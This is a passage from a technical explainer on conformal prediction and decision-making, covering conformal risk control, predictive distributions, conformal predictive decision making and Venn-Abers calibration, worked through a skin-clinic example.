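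*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) restricts the choice to m possible settings and shows that the expected loss exceeds the target by an amount of order √(log m / n). With 100 cut-offs and 1,000 calibration patients, that is about 0.07 for losses between 0 and 1. On the clinic's scale, which runs to 100, it is about 7 before any constant factor, which is more than the loss from a referral.

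*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) handles decisions that arrive one after another, without assuming exchangeability. After each decision the agent observes the loss ℓ and changes the setting λ to λ + η(ε − ℓ), where ε is the target loss and η is a step size. A low loss makes the next decision a little bolder, and a high loss makes it much more cautious.

Suppose the clinic starts with a cut-off of 0.05, aims to miss a melanoma in at most 2% of patients, and uses a step size of 0.05. The cut-off rises by 0.001 after each patient without a miss and falls by 0.049 after a miss. Since a cut-off of zero refers everybody and misses nothing, the theorem limits the misses to 22 in the first 1,000 patients, for any sequence of patients, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof adds up the changes to the cut-off, which can't keep falling because misses stop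 once it is at zero or below.

The method requires an action that is safe within a known number of steps. It also requires feedback, but a clinic that sends a patient home may not learn for months that the lesion was a melanoma. The guarantee covers only the average over time. In a simulation of a robot crossing a crowded square, the setting controlled how strongly the robot avoided people. The robot reached its goal faster than one that planned around conformal sets, because it could ignore people who weren't in its way. It was safe only with a large enough step size, and it collided with people when the step size was close to zero.

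### Max-min choices with language models

Wide sets can make the max-min rule perform badly on average. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) used language models to write replies to maths students. A separate model predicted, with 47.3% accuracy, which teaching strategy a human teacher would use at that point. For each student, the researchers generated 32 replies and chose one, either by expected utility over the strategies or by the max-min rule over a 95% conformal set of strategies.

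Replies chosen by expected utility scored 0.892 on average under a separate reward model, compared with 0.858 for replies taken at random and 0.809 for those chosen by the max-min rule. The prediction sets contained 77% of the possible strategies on average. More than half the time they included two poor strategies, giving a generic answer and telling the student the solution. These strategies had the lowest utilities, so the max-min rule favoured replies that suited them.

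For writing reviews of research papers, max-min usually improved on random choice, but expected utility gave a larger improvement in most comparisons. When Daheim and Gurevych increased the number of candidate reviews from 16 to 192 in one test, the reviews chosen by expected utility got better and those chosen by max-min got worse. These scores are averages, and an expected-utility maximiser aims for a high average. A risk-averse agent would want to know how bad the worst 5% of reviews were under each rule, which the averages don't show.

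## Turning conformal p-values into probability distributions

In the tests with language models, choosing by expected utility gave better average results than the max-min rule, but it requires a probability for every outcome, and conformal prediction supplies only p-values. Some developers of conformal prediction have therefore tried to build probabilities from p-values. One method converts each label's p-value separately and loses the guarantee. Another arranges the p-values of every possible value of a numerical outcome into something close to a probability distribution and keeps a finite-sample guarantee.

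### Converting the p-value of each label

In *From conformal to probabilistic prediction* (2014, revised 2018), Vovk, Petej and Fedorova start from the Bayesian complaint that p-values are hard to interpret, whereas probabilities combine easily with utilities. Their method uses *label-conditional* p-values, which compare a new patient's score for melanoma only with the scores of earlier patients who had melanoma.

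A counting argument explains the conversion. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 new photographs without diagnoses, and 5% of its patients have melanoma. About 50 of the 1,000 then have the disease, though the clinic doesn't know which. Their p-values for melanoma spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the p-values of a true label do, so about five of the 50 fall in each tenth of the range. If 500 of the 1,000 photographs have a melanoma p-value below 0.1, about 5 in 500 of those patients have melanoma, or 1%. If only 10 photographs have a p-value between 0.7 and 0.8, about half of those patients have it. In general,

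probability of a label ≈ (share of patients with that label) / (density of its p-values at the observed p-value),

where a density of 1 means that the p-values are as crowded there as they would be if all 1,000 were evenly spread.

The count gives the share of melanomas among patients with similar p-values. That share equals the patient's own probability only if the score ranks patients by that probability. Vovk and colleagues prove that, if the true distribution were known, such scores would be best by four measures of efficiency, including the average size of the sets. A well-chosen conformal predictor should therefore come close to this ideal. Under the ideal score, a higher p-value always means a higher probability, so the algorithm fits a density that can only fall as the p-value rises. It scales each label's results so that a p-value of 1 becomes a probability of 1, then divides each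 label's number by the sum over all labels, because the numbers need not add up to one.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on 9,298 handwritten digits from US postal data, using 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. They computed the conformal score with a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a distance suited to handwriting. They compared the method with John Platt's standard way of extracting probabilities from a support vector machine. The conformal method had a *log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right digit, of 0.0496, and Platt's had 0.0643. These correspond to typical probabilities of 95.2% and 93.8% for the right digit. The comparison favoured Platt's method in one respect, because they chose its settings using the test data.

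But the two methods also used different classifiers, so the better results may come from the nearest-neighbour classifier rather than the conversion. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, though it showed that the conversion can supply probabilities for a classifier that has no obvious way of producing them.

Vovk and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion loses the automatic validity of conformal prediction. The density is an estimate, the score only approximates the ideal one, and the final division changes the numbers again. Given the results on photographs that never repeat, no method could have guaranteed precise probabilities without further assumptions. They still hoped the strengths of conformal prediction would lead to accurate probabilities. They also point to Venn prediction, which keeps a guarantee by giving several probabilities for the same event.

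### A distribution for a numerical outcome

Suppose the clinic's model predicts how many days a rash will take to clear, and its forecast for a new patient is 50. For nine calibration patients, the actual number of days minus the forecast was −9, −6, −4, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Adding these residuals to the new forecast gives nine points: 41, 44, 46, 49, 50, 52, 53, 55 and 60.

The clinic uses the signed residual as the score, so a high score means that the rash lasted longer than expected. For a candidate number of days y, it computes the share of the ten scores, counting the new patient's, that are below the score of y. This is a p-value that looks in one direction only. As y increases, the share climbs from 0 to 1 in steps, like a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of an outcome no larger than y. Vovk (2017), in *Universally consistent predictive distributions*,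 calls the result a *conformal predictive distribution*. With n residuals, if y lies strictly between the i-th and the next of the sorted points, its value is

Q(y) = (i + τ) / (n + 1),

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1 that decides how to count the new patient's own score. Running τ from 0 to 1 gives a band. The band is 0 to 0.1 below 41 days, 0.1 to 0.2 between 41 and 44, and so on up to 0.9 to 1 above 60 days. If the clinic ignored the model and used past recovery times as the points, this would be a procedure that Arthur Dempster and Bruce Hill proposed in the 1960s.

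A single distribution gives prediction intervals at many levels. The nine points divide the line into ten gaps, and a new outcome is equally likely to fall in any of them, so it lies between 41 and 60 days with probability 80% and between 44 and 55 days with probability 60%.

Now suppose the clinic can book a follow-up appointment for day 54. Booking has a loss of 1 and avoids a loss of 4 if the patient still has the rash that day, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a rash lasting more than 54 days is above 0.25. Seven points are below 54, so Q(54) lies between 0.7 and 0.8 and the chance of a longer rash lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Not booking therefore has an expected loss between 0.8 and 1.2, which could be above or below the loss from booking, so the distribution doesn't determine the better choice. Drawing τ at random would make the decision arbitrary, since τ = 0.3 gives a chance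 of 0.27 and an appointment, while τ = 0.8 gives 0.22 and no appointment.

*Inductive Venn-Abers and related regressors* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires some imprecision. With n residuals, the band is 1/(n + 1) wide except at the points themselves, so with 999 residuals it would be only 0.001 wide and would rarely leave a decision undetermined.

The band from 0.2 to 0.3 is narrow, but it may not contain the true chance that this rash lasts beyond day 54. Its endpoints are averages over many possible sets of nine patients. If patients are independent and the residuals have no ties, the true share of patients whose residual exceeds the seventh smallest of nine is 0.3 on average, but its standard deviation from one set of nine to another is 0.14, so the band is not a confidence interval.

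The ends of the distribution cause another difficulty, because the nine points carry a probability of 0.1 each and the remaining 0.1 falls below 41 days or above 60. Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions*, explain that this remainder sits at plus and minus infinity, so the function is not a true distribution function. A clinic can't compute an average recovery time from it without deciding where to put the remaining 0.1. Tudor and colleagues move that weight onto the real line and then smooth the steps into a density. They show that the corrected distribution departs from the original guarantee by an amount that shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows.

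They want a density partly because it allows Bayesian updating. Their application is house prices, where a record may lack a feature such as the energy label. A density for the price given the features lets a valuer infer the probable energy label from a known price. Naively differentiating the step function would leave only nine spikes, so they treat recovering a density as a separate estimation problem.

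A score produces a distribution only if its p-value rises steadily with y, which holds automatically in the split method with a signed residual. Vovk's construction needs more care when the model retrains with the new patient included. Suppose the model forecasts that each patient will recover in the same time as their nearest neighbour. The new patient's forecast is 50 days, and the new patient is the nearest neighbour of an earlier patient who took 60 days. The earlier patient's residual then depends on the new patient's unknown outcome. The two residuals are equal when that outcome is 55 days, halfway between 50 and 60, so the earlier patient's point in the distribution is at 55. On average only about one earlier patient needs this adjustment, but the exact guarantee depends on it.

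### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns the height of the distribution function at the outcome that actually occurs. If the patients are exchangeable and τ is random, then for every α between 0 and 1,

P(Q(actual outcome) ≤ α) = α.

Q evaluated at the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1. The proof uses the same rank argument as the proof of coverage. The rank of the new residual places Q in one of ten equally likely bands, and τ spreads it evenly within the band. So outcomes fall in the lowest 20% of their predictive distributions exactly 20% of the time. As with prediction sets, the values of Q are also independent across patients if the clinic retrains after each one.

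Uniformity would be a demanding requirement if every patient received the same continuous distribution, because the p-values would be uniform only if that distribution were the true one. But the distributions differ from patient to patient, and uniformity is guaranteed only on average over all patients, so an individual patient's distribution can still be wrong.

Suppose half the clinic's patients have a forecast of 30 days and recover in 35, and the other half have a forecast of 70 and recover in 65. Half of all residuals are then +5 and half are −5, so with plenty of calibration data, every patient gets a distribution with half its weight five days above the forecast and half five days below. The first group's outcomes always fall in the upper half of their distributions and the second group's in the lower half, so the outcomes' positions within their distributions are uniform overall.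 Yet the clinic gives patients with a forecast of 70 a 50% chance of still having the rash on day 70, and would book them all follow-up appointments, although they all recover by day 65.

Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2025) call this property *probabilistic calibration* in *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees*, and warn that it is often too weak for decisions. The theorem about acting on calibrated forecasts requires *auto-calibration*, meaning that among patients who receive a given distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. Allen and colleagues propose a way to get closer to auto-calibration.

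Their simplest version divides patients into groups, for example by forecast, and uses the recorded outcomes in a group as the distribution for its members. This distribution is auto-calibrated on the records by construction. Adding the new patient's true outcome to the group gives a distribution that is calibrated for that patient too, because under exchangeability the new patient is equally likely to be any member of the group. Since the clinic doesn't know that outcome, it computes the distribution for every possible value and reports the band these distributions span. The band is sure to contain a calibrated distribution, but the clinic can't tell which one it is.

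Grouping would correct the 50% forecast in the example, because the patients with a forecast of 70 would form their own group and every record in that group would be 65 days. But grouping also widens the band. A group of m earlier patients gives a width of 1/(m + 1), so splitting the nine calibration patients into three groups of three would increase the width from 0.1 to 0.25.

A second version assumes that patients with longer predicted recoveries tend to take longer to recover, and forms the groups from the data. Its calibration guarantee holds even if that assumption is false. The band is wider for patients unlike those in the records, and Allen and colleagues interpret this width as a measure of how little is known about such patients. Both versions did better than existing conformal predictive distributions at forecasting European temperatures and the length of stays in Swiss intensive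 care units.

A stronger guarantee is possible with unlimited data. Vovk proves that one conformal predictive system is *universally consistent*, which means that its distributions approach the true distribution for the individual patient, whatever process generates the data, provided the patients are independent draws. The system divides the inputs into cells and compares a new patient mainly with others in the same cell. The cells shrink as data accumulate, but slowly enough that the number of patients in each cell still grows. The theorem does not specify how many patients are enough, because that number depends on the unknown process. The result is therefore compatible with the limits on assumption-free intervals for probabilities.

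### Choosing an action by predicting its utility

Conformal predictive distributions require a numerical outcome, and the clinic's diagnoses are labels. Vovk and Bendtsen (2017), in *Conformal predictive decision making*, get around this by predicting the utility of each action, which is always a number. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take one action, such as sending the patient home.
2. Replace the diagnosis in every past record with the utility that the action would have had for that patient.
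3. Build a conformal predictive distribution for the utility of that action for the new patient, and compute its average.
4. Repeat for the other actions and take the one with the highest average.

The second step is possible because a clinic that knows a patient's diagnosis can look up the loss of every action, including those it didn't take. Suppose the score ignores the photographs, and 14 of 19 past patients had benign lesions, four had eczema and one had melanoma. Each record has a weight of 1/20.

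| Action | Total loss over the 19 records | Estimated loss for the new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 108 | 5.40 |
| Cream | 114 | 5.70 |
| Refer | 76 | 3.80 |

The clinic refers the patient. The estimate for referral is 3.80, although a referral always has a loss of 4, because the weights add up to only 19/20. Vovk and Bendtsen point out that the weights fall short by the same amount for every action, so the estimates can still be compared, though they aren't quite expected values.

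The missing twentieth can change the decision, however. If the 19 records had contained 15 benign lesions, four cases of eczema and no melanoma, the estimated loss would be 0.40 for sending the patient home and 3.80 for referral. A cautious clinic might assign the missing weight to the worst loss of each action, which would add 100/20 to the first estimate and 4/20 to the second. Referral would then have the lower estimated loss, 4.0 against 5.4.

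Vovk and Bendtsen illustrate the method with a public dataset of mushrooms described by 22 attributes. Eating an edible mushroom has a utility of 1 and eating a poisonous one −10, while leaving an edible mushroom has a utility of 0 and leaving a poisonous one 1. Eating is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the mushroom is edible is above 11/12, or about 92%. They compared their method with eating every mushroom that a nearest-neighbour rule predicted to be edible, using training sets of 4 to 20 mushrooms and 1,000 random draws of each size. Their method had the higher average utility with small training sets, and the advantage shrank as the predictions improved. The nearest-neighbour rule ignores the utilities, so any method that took them into account would have had a good chance of beating it.

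The main theoretical result is that *regret* goes to zero as data accumulate, if there are finitely many actions, the utilities are bounded and the predictive system is universally consistent. Regret is the expected utility of the best action for a patient minus that of the chosen action, both computed from the true probabilities. Consistency makes the estimated average utility of each action approach the true one. Because there are finitely many actions, the true expected utility of the action that looks best then approaches that of the best action.

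Vovk and Bendtsen note that this proof does not use the finite-sample guarantee. Any consistent forecasting method would have the same property, and Vovk's paper on consistency includes a simple non-conformal one that uses the outcomes of past patients in the same cell. So the theorem alone is no reason to prefer conformal distributions. The theorem also doesn't cover the mushroom test, because the nearest-neighbour score gives nearly the same shape of distribution for every mushroom and so isn't universally consistent.

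They state no finite-sample guarantee about the decisions. A guarantee does hold for each action taken separately. If the clinic sent every patient home, for example, the actual losses would fall uniformly across their predictive distributions. But this guarantee concerns ranks, averaged over patients, so it doesn't bound the expected loss, which at the clinic comes mostly from the one patient in twenty with melanoma. It also applies only to an action fixed in advance, while the method picks its action after seeing the estimates.

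### The bias toward the best-looking action

The action with the lowest estimated loss tends to have an estimate that is too low. Suppose all the clinic's patients look alike and have the probabilities from the first example, 0.78 for benign, 0.17 for eczema and 0.05 for melanoma. The clinic draws 19 independent records, estimates the losses as above and chooses the action with the lowest estimate. The records contain no melanoma with probability 0.95¹⁹, about 38%. In that case referral never has the lowest estimate, and the clinic nearly always sends the patient home. If the records contain at least one melanoma, the estimated loss of sending the patient home is at least 5 and the clinic refers.

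| Policy | Average estimated loss | Average actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always send home | 5.07 | 5.34 |
| Always refer | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| Follow the lowest estimate | 2.5 | 4.5 |

For an action chosen in advance, the estimated loss is too low by only the missing twentieth. Each predictive distribution still satisfies its guarantee when the method picks the action, but the actual loss is then almost twice the estimate, and the clinic would do better to refer everyone.

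The bias grows with the number of actions. If several treatments are equally good and their estimated utilities have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three treatments, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred.

Vovk and Bendtsen give an extreme case. An agent names any finite set of numbers and gets a utility of 2 if the outcome is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Naming nothing gives a utility of 1. If the outcome varies continuously, it almost never equals a number named in advance, so the agent should name nothing. But naming all the past outcomes would have given a utility of 2 on every record. With 19 records, the estimated utility of doing so is 1.9, against 0.95 for naming nothing, so the method chooses it and almost always gets 0. Vovk and Bendtsen consider the example exotic, but it is part of the reason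 they restrict their theory to finitely many actions. They warn that a very large finite number of actions can cause the same problem. The clinic's table shows a milder version with only three actions.

One remedy is to divide the records, choosing the action with one part and estimating its utility with the other. Because the second part was not used to choose the action, the estimate is as good as it would be for any fixed action, but each step has less data. Zheng and Jin addressed the same problem for prediction sets by requiring coverage for the action the agent ends up choosing.

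### Tests against Bayesian and point predictions

For several years the method had few tests beyond the mushroom example. Lanngren, Toremark and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Decision Making*, compared it with Bayesian decisions, which use a predictive distribution from a Bayesian model, and with decisions based on a single predicted number. Lanngren and Toremark (2025) describe the experiments in detail in a master's thesis of the same title.

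The thesis first modifies the method to build one conformal predictive distribution for the outcome itself and then apply every action's utilities to it, as a Bayesian would. This takes less computation than building one distribution per action. The modified version works only for numerical outcomes, and Lanngren and Toremark leave open whether its regret also goes to zero. It generally beat the original, but when the utilities were extremely lopsided, the original was sometimes as good or slightly better. They suggest that turning outcomes into utilities before training, as the original does, hides some of the structure in the data.

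The experiments used four synthetic datasets, one linear and three nonlinear, with outcomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The task was to decide whether an outcome would exceed 0.5. On two of the datasets, a correct decision had a utility of 1 and a mistake had a utility of −5. A "slightly skewed" alternative gave −10 for missing an outcome above 0.5 and −2 for a false alarm. The noise and the amount of data also varied, and each experiment was repeated 50 or 100 times.

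In the online version, the methods began with 25 labelled cases and learned from each of the next 75 as it arrived. The inductive version corresponds to split conformal prediction. There, the conformal method trained on 160 cases and calibrated on 40, and the test set had 50 cases.

| Setting | Online version | Inductive version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear data | Conformal clearly worse than Bayesian and point methods | Conformal best overall, with a perfect score when there was little noise |
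| Nonlinear data, little noise | Conformal often worse | Conformal best, in a few cases by a small margin |
| Nonlinear data, more noise and skewed utilities | Conformal best on two of three datasets | Conformal best, or level with the best |

The paper concludes that the online version was generally worse than the alternatives, although it showed signs of being more robust to noise and skewed utilities. It found the inductive version consistently better. Lanngren and Toremark attribute the online result on linear data to the method being valid without relying on the assumptions of linear regression, which makes its distributions wider than necessary when those assumptions are true. The inductive distributions were much narrower. The two settings also used different amounts of data, so the comparison can't show which version is better for a given number of cases, although the ranking of the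 methods mostly stayed the same when the researchers reduced the data.

The rival methods may have been weaker than they needed to be. With the slightly skewed utilities, an agent should act as if the outcome will exceed 0.5 whenever the probability of that is above 3/14, or 21%. The point method always compared its prediction with 0.5, although a user who knew the utilities could have used past data to lower that cut-off. The thesis sets out the Bayesian method as a calculation of expected utility, but also treats the mean of the Bayesian distribution as sufficient for the decision. That is correct only when both mistakes are equally bad, so if the experiments used only the mean, they left out the probabilities that are the Bayesian method's main advantage.

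This objection doesn't explain the results with symmetric utilities, where the inductive conformal method also did better. With these utilities, however, the better action depends only on whether the median of the distribution is above 0.5. The conformal median is the model's prediction plus the median calibration residual, so a conformal method and a point method that share a model can differ only by that small shift. A clear gap between them is therefore probably due to a correction for a biased model, or to a difference in how the models were trained, and is weak evidence that the rest of the distribution is useful.

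## Giving two probabilities so that one is calibrated

Conformal predictive distributions apply to numerical outcomes and give each probability as a narrow range. *Venn prediction* similarly gives two probabilities for a yes/no outcome, such as melanoma or no melanoma, and guarantees that one of them is calibrated for any sample size.

### Trying both labels

A Venn predictor sorts cases into groups, using any rule that ignores the order in which the cases arrived. The clinic first supposes that the new patient does not have melanoma and calculates p₀, the share of people in the patient's group who have melanoma, counting the new patient. It then supposes that the patient does have melanoma and calculates the share again to get p₁. If two of five earlier patients had melanoma and the clinic put everybody in one group, p₀ would be 2/6 and p₁ would be 3/6.

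A single group ignores the photograph. Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, use a model's scores to form the groups, on the assumption that a higher score means a higher probability. Their tool is *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. ("Abers" comes from the initials of the five statisticians who published the technique in 1955.)

Suppose the model gave the five earlier patients melanoma scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and their labels are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means the patient had melanoma. The new patient's score is 0.7.

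1. Add the new patient with label 0. In order of score, the labels are now 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. Wherever the sequence falls, pool the neighbours and give them their average. The 1 at 0.6 comes before the 0 at 0.7, so pool them to get 1/2. This is still higher than the 0 at 0.8, so pool all three to get 1/3. The curve is now 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1.
3. Read off the curve at 0.7. This gives p₀ = 1/3.
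4. Repeat with label 1. The labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the same three patients pool to 2/3, and p₁ = 2/3.

The usual way to calibrate with isotonic regression is to fit the curve once, to the five earlier patients, and use it for everyone else. The last column of the table combines each pair into a single number, using a formula explained below.

| New patient's score | Curve fitted once | p₀ and p₁ | Merged |
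|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 and 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.70 | 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1/2 and 1 | 2/3 |

The single curve gives a patient who scores 0.95 a melanoma probability of 1, based on one earlier patient. A forecast of 0 or 1 that turns out to be wrong has an infinite log loss. Vovk and Petej tested the single curve on nine datasets with six classifiers, and it made at least one such mistake every time.

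The original Venn–Abers method retrains the model for each possible label, as full conformal prediction does. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) gives a faster version that trains the model once and fits the curves to a separate calibration set.

### Why one of the two is calibrated

Let Y be the new patient's true label, and let p_Y be p₁ if the patient has melanoma and p₀ if not. If the patients are exchangeable, then for every value p that p_Y can take,

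P(Y = 1 | p_Y = p) = p.

To prove this, suppose we see all six completed records, including the new patient's true diagnosis, but don't know which record is the new one. The rising curve fitted to these records has the value p_Y at the new patient's score, because the records include the true label. Pooling replaces labels by their average, so in any group where the curve has the value p, a fraction p of the patients have melanoma. By exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the six. If we then learn that the curve's value for the new patient is p, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the patients with that value, and so has melanoma with probability p.

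The doctor can't tell which of the two numbers is p_Y without knowing the diagnosis. The theorem also holds for a useless method. If every patient formed a separate group, p₀ would always be 0 and p₁ always 1, so p_Y would equal the true label and be perfectly calibrated. A pair is useful only if its two numbers are close together and the groups separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Vovk and Petej also prove a converse. Under mild conditions, any method that ignores the order of the records and always includes a calibrated probability in its output must include both numbers from some Venn predictor. Similarly, every method with valid prediction sets for exchangeable data is a conformal method.

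### What the gap between the numbers means

If the curve groups a new patient with the same m earlier patients whichever label the clinic tries, p₀ and p₁ differ by 1/(m + 1). With 40 earlier patients, one of whom had melanoma, p₀ is 1/41, or 2.4%, and p₁ is 2/41, or 4.9%. With 4,000 earlier patients, the gap would be 0.025 percentage points.

The range between the two probabilities is not guaranteed to contain the patient's true probability, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), a comparison of calibration methods, states that it is. Suppose 3% of all patients of this kind have melanoma. The range contains 3% only if exactly one of the 40 earlier patients had the disease, which has a probability of 37%. With 4,000 earlier patients, it contains 3% only if exactly 120 of them had the disease, which has a probability of under 4%. With more data, the range becomes narrower and misses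 the true rate more often.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) explain in *Distribution-free binary classification* that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the error in estimating a rate from n records shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. In this example, the standard error of the melanoma rate is 2.7 percentage points with 40 records. With 4,000 records it is 0.27 points, more than ten times the gap.

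The theorem still holds in this example because p_Y depends on the new patient's diagnosis. It equals 2/41 if one earlier patient had melanoma and the new patient has it too, or if two earlier patients had it and the new patient does not. The new patient has melanoma in 2/41, or 4.9%, of these cases. That percentage is a frequency across both situations. When a doctor sees one earlier melanoma, the new patient's chance is still 3%.

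The gap between the two probabilities measures how much one additional record could change the forecast. Vovk and Petej point out that if the model is very flexible and retrains on the new patient, the gap can stay large even with a huge dataset. A large gap is therefore a sign that the forecast is sensitive to individual records, but a small gap does not show that the forecast is accurate.

### Merging the pair into one number

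Many uses of a forecast require a single probability p. For log loss, Vovk and Petej choose the p that minimises the worst regret. If the patient has melanoma, using p instead of p₁ adds ln(p₁/p) to the loss. If not, using p instead of p₀ adds ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)). The first amount falls as p rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

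For the patient with a score of 0.7, the formula gives (2/3)/(4/3) = 1/2. If the group is the same under both labels and contains k melanomas among m earlier patients, the formula simplifies to (k + 1)/(m + 2), Laplace's rule for estimating a probability from k successes in m trials. The corresponding formula for squared error moves the midpoint of the pair a little towards 1/2, and it also gives 1/2 for this patient.

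Merging the two probabilities loses the exact guarantee. The theorem applies to p_Y, which depends on the new patient's diagnosis, but the clinic has to compute the merged number without knowing that diagnosis. For the group with 40 records and a true rate of 3%, the merged forecast is 2.4% if the records include no melanomas, 4.8% if they include one and 7.1% if they include two. The new patient's chance is 3% in all three cases, so none of these forecasts is calibrated. Ye et al. (2026) acknowledge this loss in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization*. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of software that detects an irregular heartbeat, attributes the validity guarantee to the merged scores, but the theorem does not support that claim.

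Merged forecasts have still done well in tests. Vovk and colleagues predicted a yes/no outcome in a standard dataset called Adult, using 4,000 cases to train each of six models and 1,000 to calibrate it. Merged forecasts had a lower log loss than Platt's method for all six. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to be overconfident, the loss fell from 0.553 to 0.484, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 1. Averaging over several splits of the data lowered it to 0.475.

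*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) reports that Venn–Abers calibration reduced the log loss of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, by an average of 12.6% and helped in 84.7% of 150 test splits.

The exact guarantee may contribute little to the improvement. Vovk and Petej also tried a simplified version that reuses the training data for calibration and can break the guarantee. It had the lowest log loss on four of their nine datasets, and the guaranteed version had the lowest on another four. The extra record probably helps both versions by keeping forecasts away from 0 and 1.

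Vovk and Petej merged the two probabilities into one only to compare their method with others. They advise users to keep both, because the gap between them gives information about uncertainty.

### When the threshold lies between the two numbers

The choice is easy if both probabilities lead to the same action. For a lesion that is either benign or melanoma, the clinic's losses make referral the better action when the probability of melanoma is above 4%, so referral is better at both 1/3 and 2/3.

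With 2.4% and 4.9%, the doctor needs a further rule, and reasonable rules disagree:

| Rule | Sending home | Referring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case expected loss | 4.88 | 4.00 | Refer |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.88 | 1.56 | Send home |
| Expected loss at the merged probability, 4.76% | 4.76 | 4.00 | Refer |

If 4.9% is the calibrated probability, sending the patient home has an expected loss 0.88 higher than referral. If 2.4% is the calibrated probability, referral has an expected loss 1.56 higher than sending the patient home. The regret rule is equivalent to acting on the midpoint, 3.66%. The merged probability is higher than the midpoint because log loss heavily penalises low forecasts for events that then happen. Log loss doesn't depend on the clinic's losses, so a clinic that wants to limit its regret should compute regret from its loss table.

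The stakes are small in this example, at most 1.56 per patient if one of the two numbers is right. As records accumulate, the threshold falls between the numbers for fewer patients. But no rule based only on the two numbers allows for a true rate outside their range, such as 7%. To allow for such a rate, the clinic needs a confidence interval for the group's melanoma rate, which is wider.

The method also needs adapting to handle all three of the clinic's diagnoses. Ye et al. apply a separate Venn–Abers predictor to each class against all the others, which would give the clinic three pairs of probabilities. The merged probabilities would not necessarily sum to one, and calibrating each diagnosis separately does not ensure that the expected losses are right.

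### Why the scores have to be grouped

Gupta and colleagues study what a method that outputs a single probability can guarantee for every possible distribution of the data. They show that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated only if each forecast is the exact average outcome in some group of cases. Because nobody can learn exact averages from a finite sample, Gupta and colleagues use approximate calibration, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is within ε of the true frequency among cases that receive it.

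Whether ε can shrink to zero depends on whether the method can give different scores the same forecast. Platt's method, beta calibration and *temperature scaling*, which divides a neural network's raw outputs by a constant, all pass the scores through a strictly increasing curve, so patients with different scores get different forecasts. If no two patients have the same score, no two get the same forecast, and the clinic again can't tell the coin world from the fixed world.

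Suppose such a method guaranteed an error of at most ε. The interval from ε below the forecast to ε above it would then be valid for the frequency. By an extension of Barber's argument, if scores never repeat, the interval would also have to contain the label, coded as 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − α. If half the patients with every score have the disease, the interval's average length must then be at least 0.5 − α. Its length is 2ε, so at α = 0.10, ε must be at least 0.20, however many records the clinic collects.

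Grouping scores avoids the problem, because each group has a frequency that the clinic can estimate. For B groups fixed in advance, Gupta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − α, every group's observed frequency is within

√(2V ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N

of its true frequency, where N is the number of calibration cases in the group and V is the variance of their labels. Take ten groups, α = 0.10 and a group with an observed melanoma rate of 5%. With 1,000 patients in the group, the margin is 4.0 percentage points, so the true rate could be on either side of the clinic's 4% threshold. With 10,000 patients the margin is 0.9 points, and the clinic can conclude that referral is right for the group as a whole.

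This theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it doesn't show that smooth curves work badly on real data. In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, beta calibration matched or slightly beat Venn–Abers on four of the five models that most needed calibration.

Isotonic regression groups scores by pooling them, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, show that for independent data and under mild regularity conditions, the average squared calibration error of each of the two curves behind a Venn–Abers pair shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). Halving the typical error therefore takes about eight times as much data. With enough data, the doctor no longer needs to know which of the two numbers is right. Gupta and colleagues conjecture a finite-sample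 version, in which some number between p₀ and p₁ is calibrated to within the gap plus a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. They proved such a result only for groups formed without looking at the labels.

### The same recipe gives prediction sets

Van der Laan and Alaa extend Venn prediction from averages, which minimise squared error, to any quantity that minimises a loss, such as a quantile. Conformal prediction is the same method applied to a quantile of the nonconformity scores.

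In the first example, the clinic can add the new patient's score for each candidate diagnosis to the 19 calibration scores, take the 18th smallest of the 20 as a threshold, and keep the diagnosis if its score is no higher. Benign has a score of 0.22, which gives a threshold of 0.70, so the clinic keeps it. Eczema has a score of 0.83, which gives a threshold of 0.83, so the clinic just keeps it. Melanoma has a score of 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.85, so the clinic drops it. The result is the same set as before, {benign, eczema}.

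Both methods' guarantees therefore apply to a quantity that depends on the unknown label. This isn't a problem for a prediction set, because the method tests each possible diagnosis against its own threshold and includes the true one at the promised rate. But a probability forecast has to be a single number given before the diagnosis is known, so the doctor is left with two candidate probabilities.

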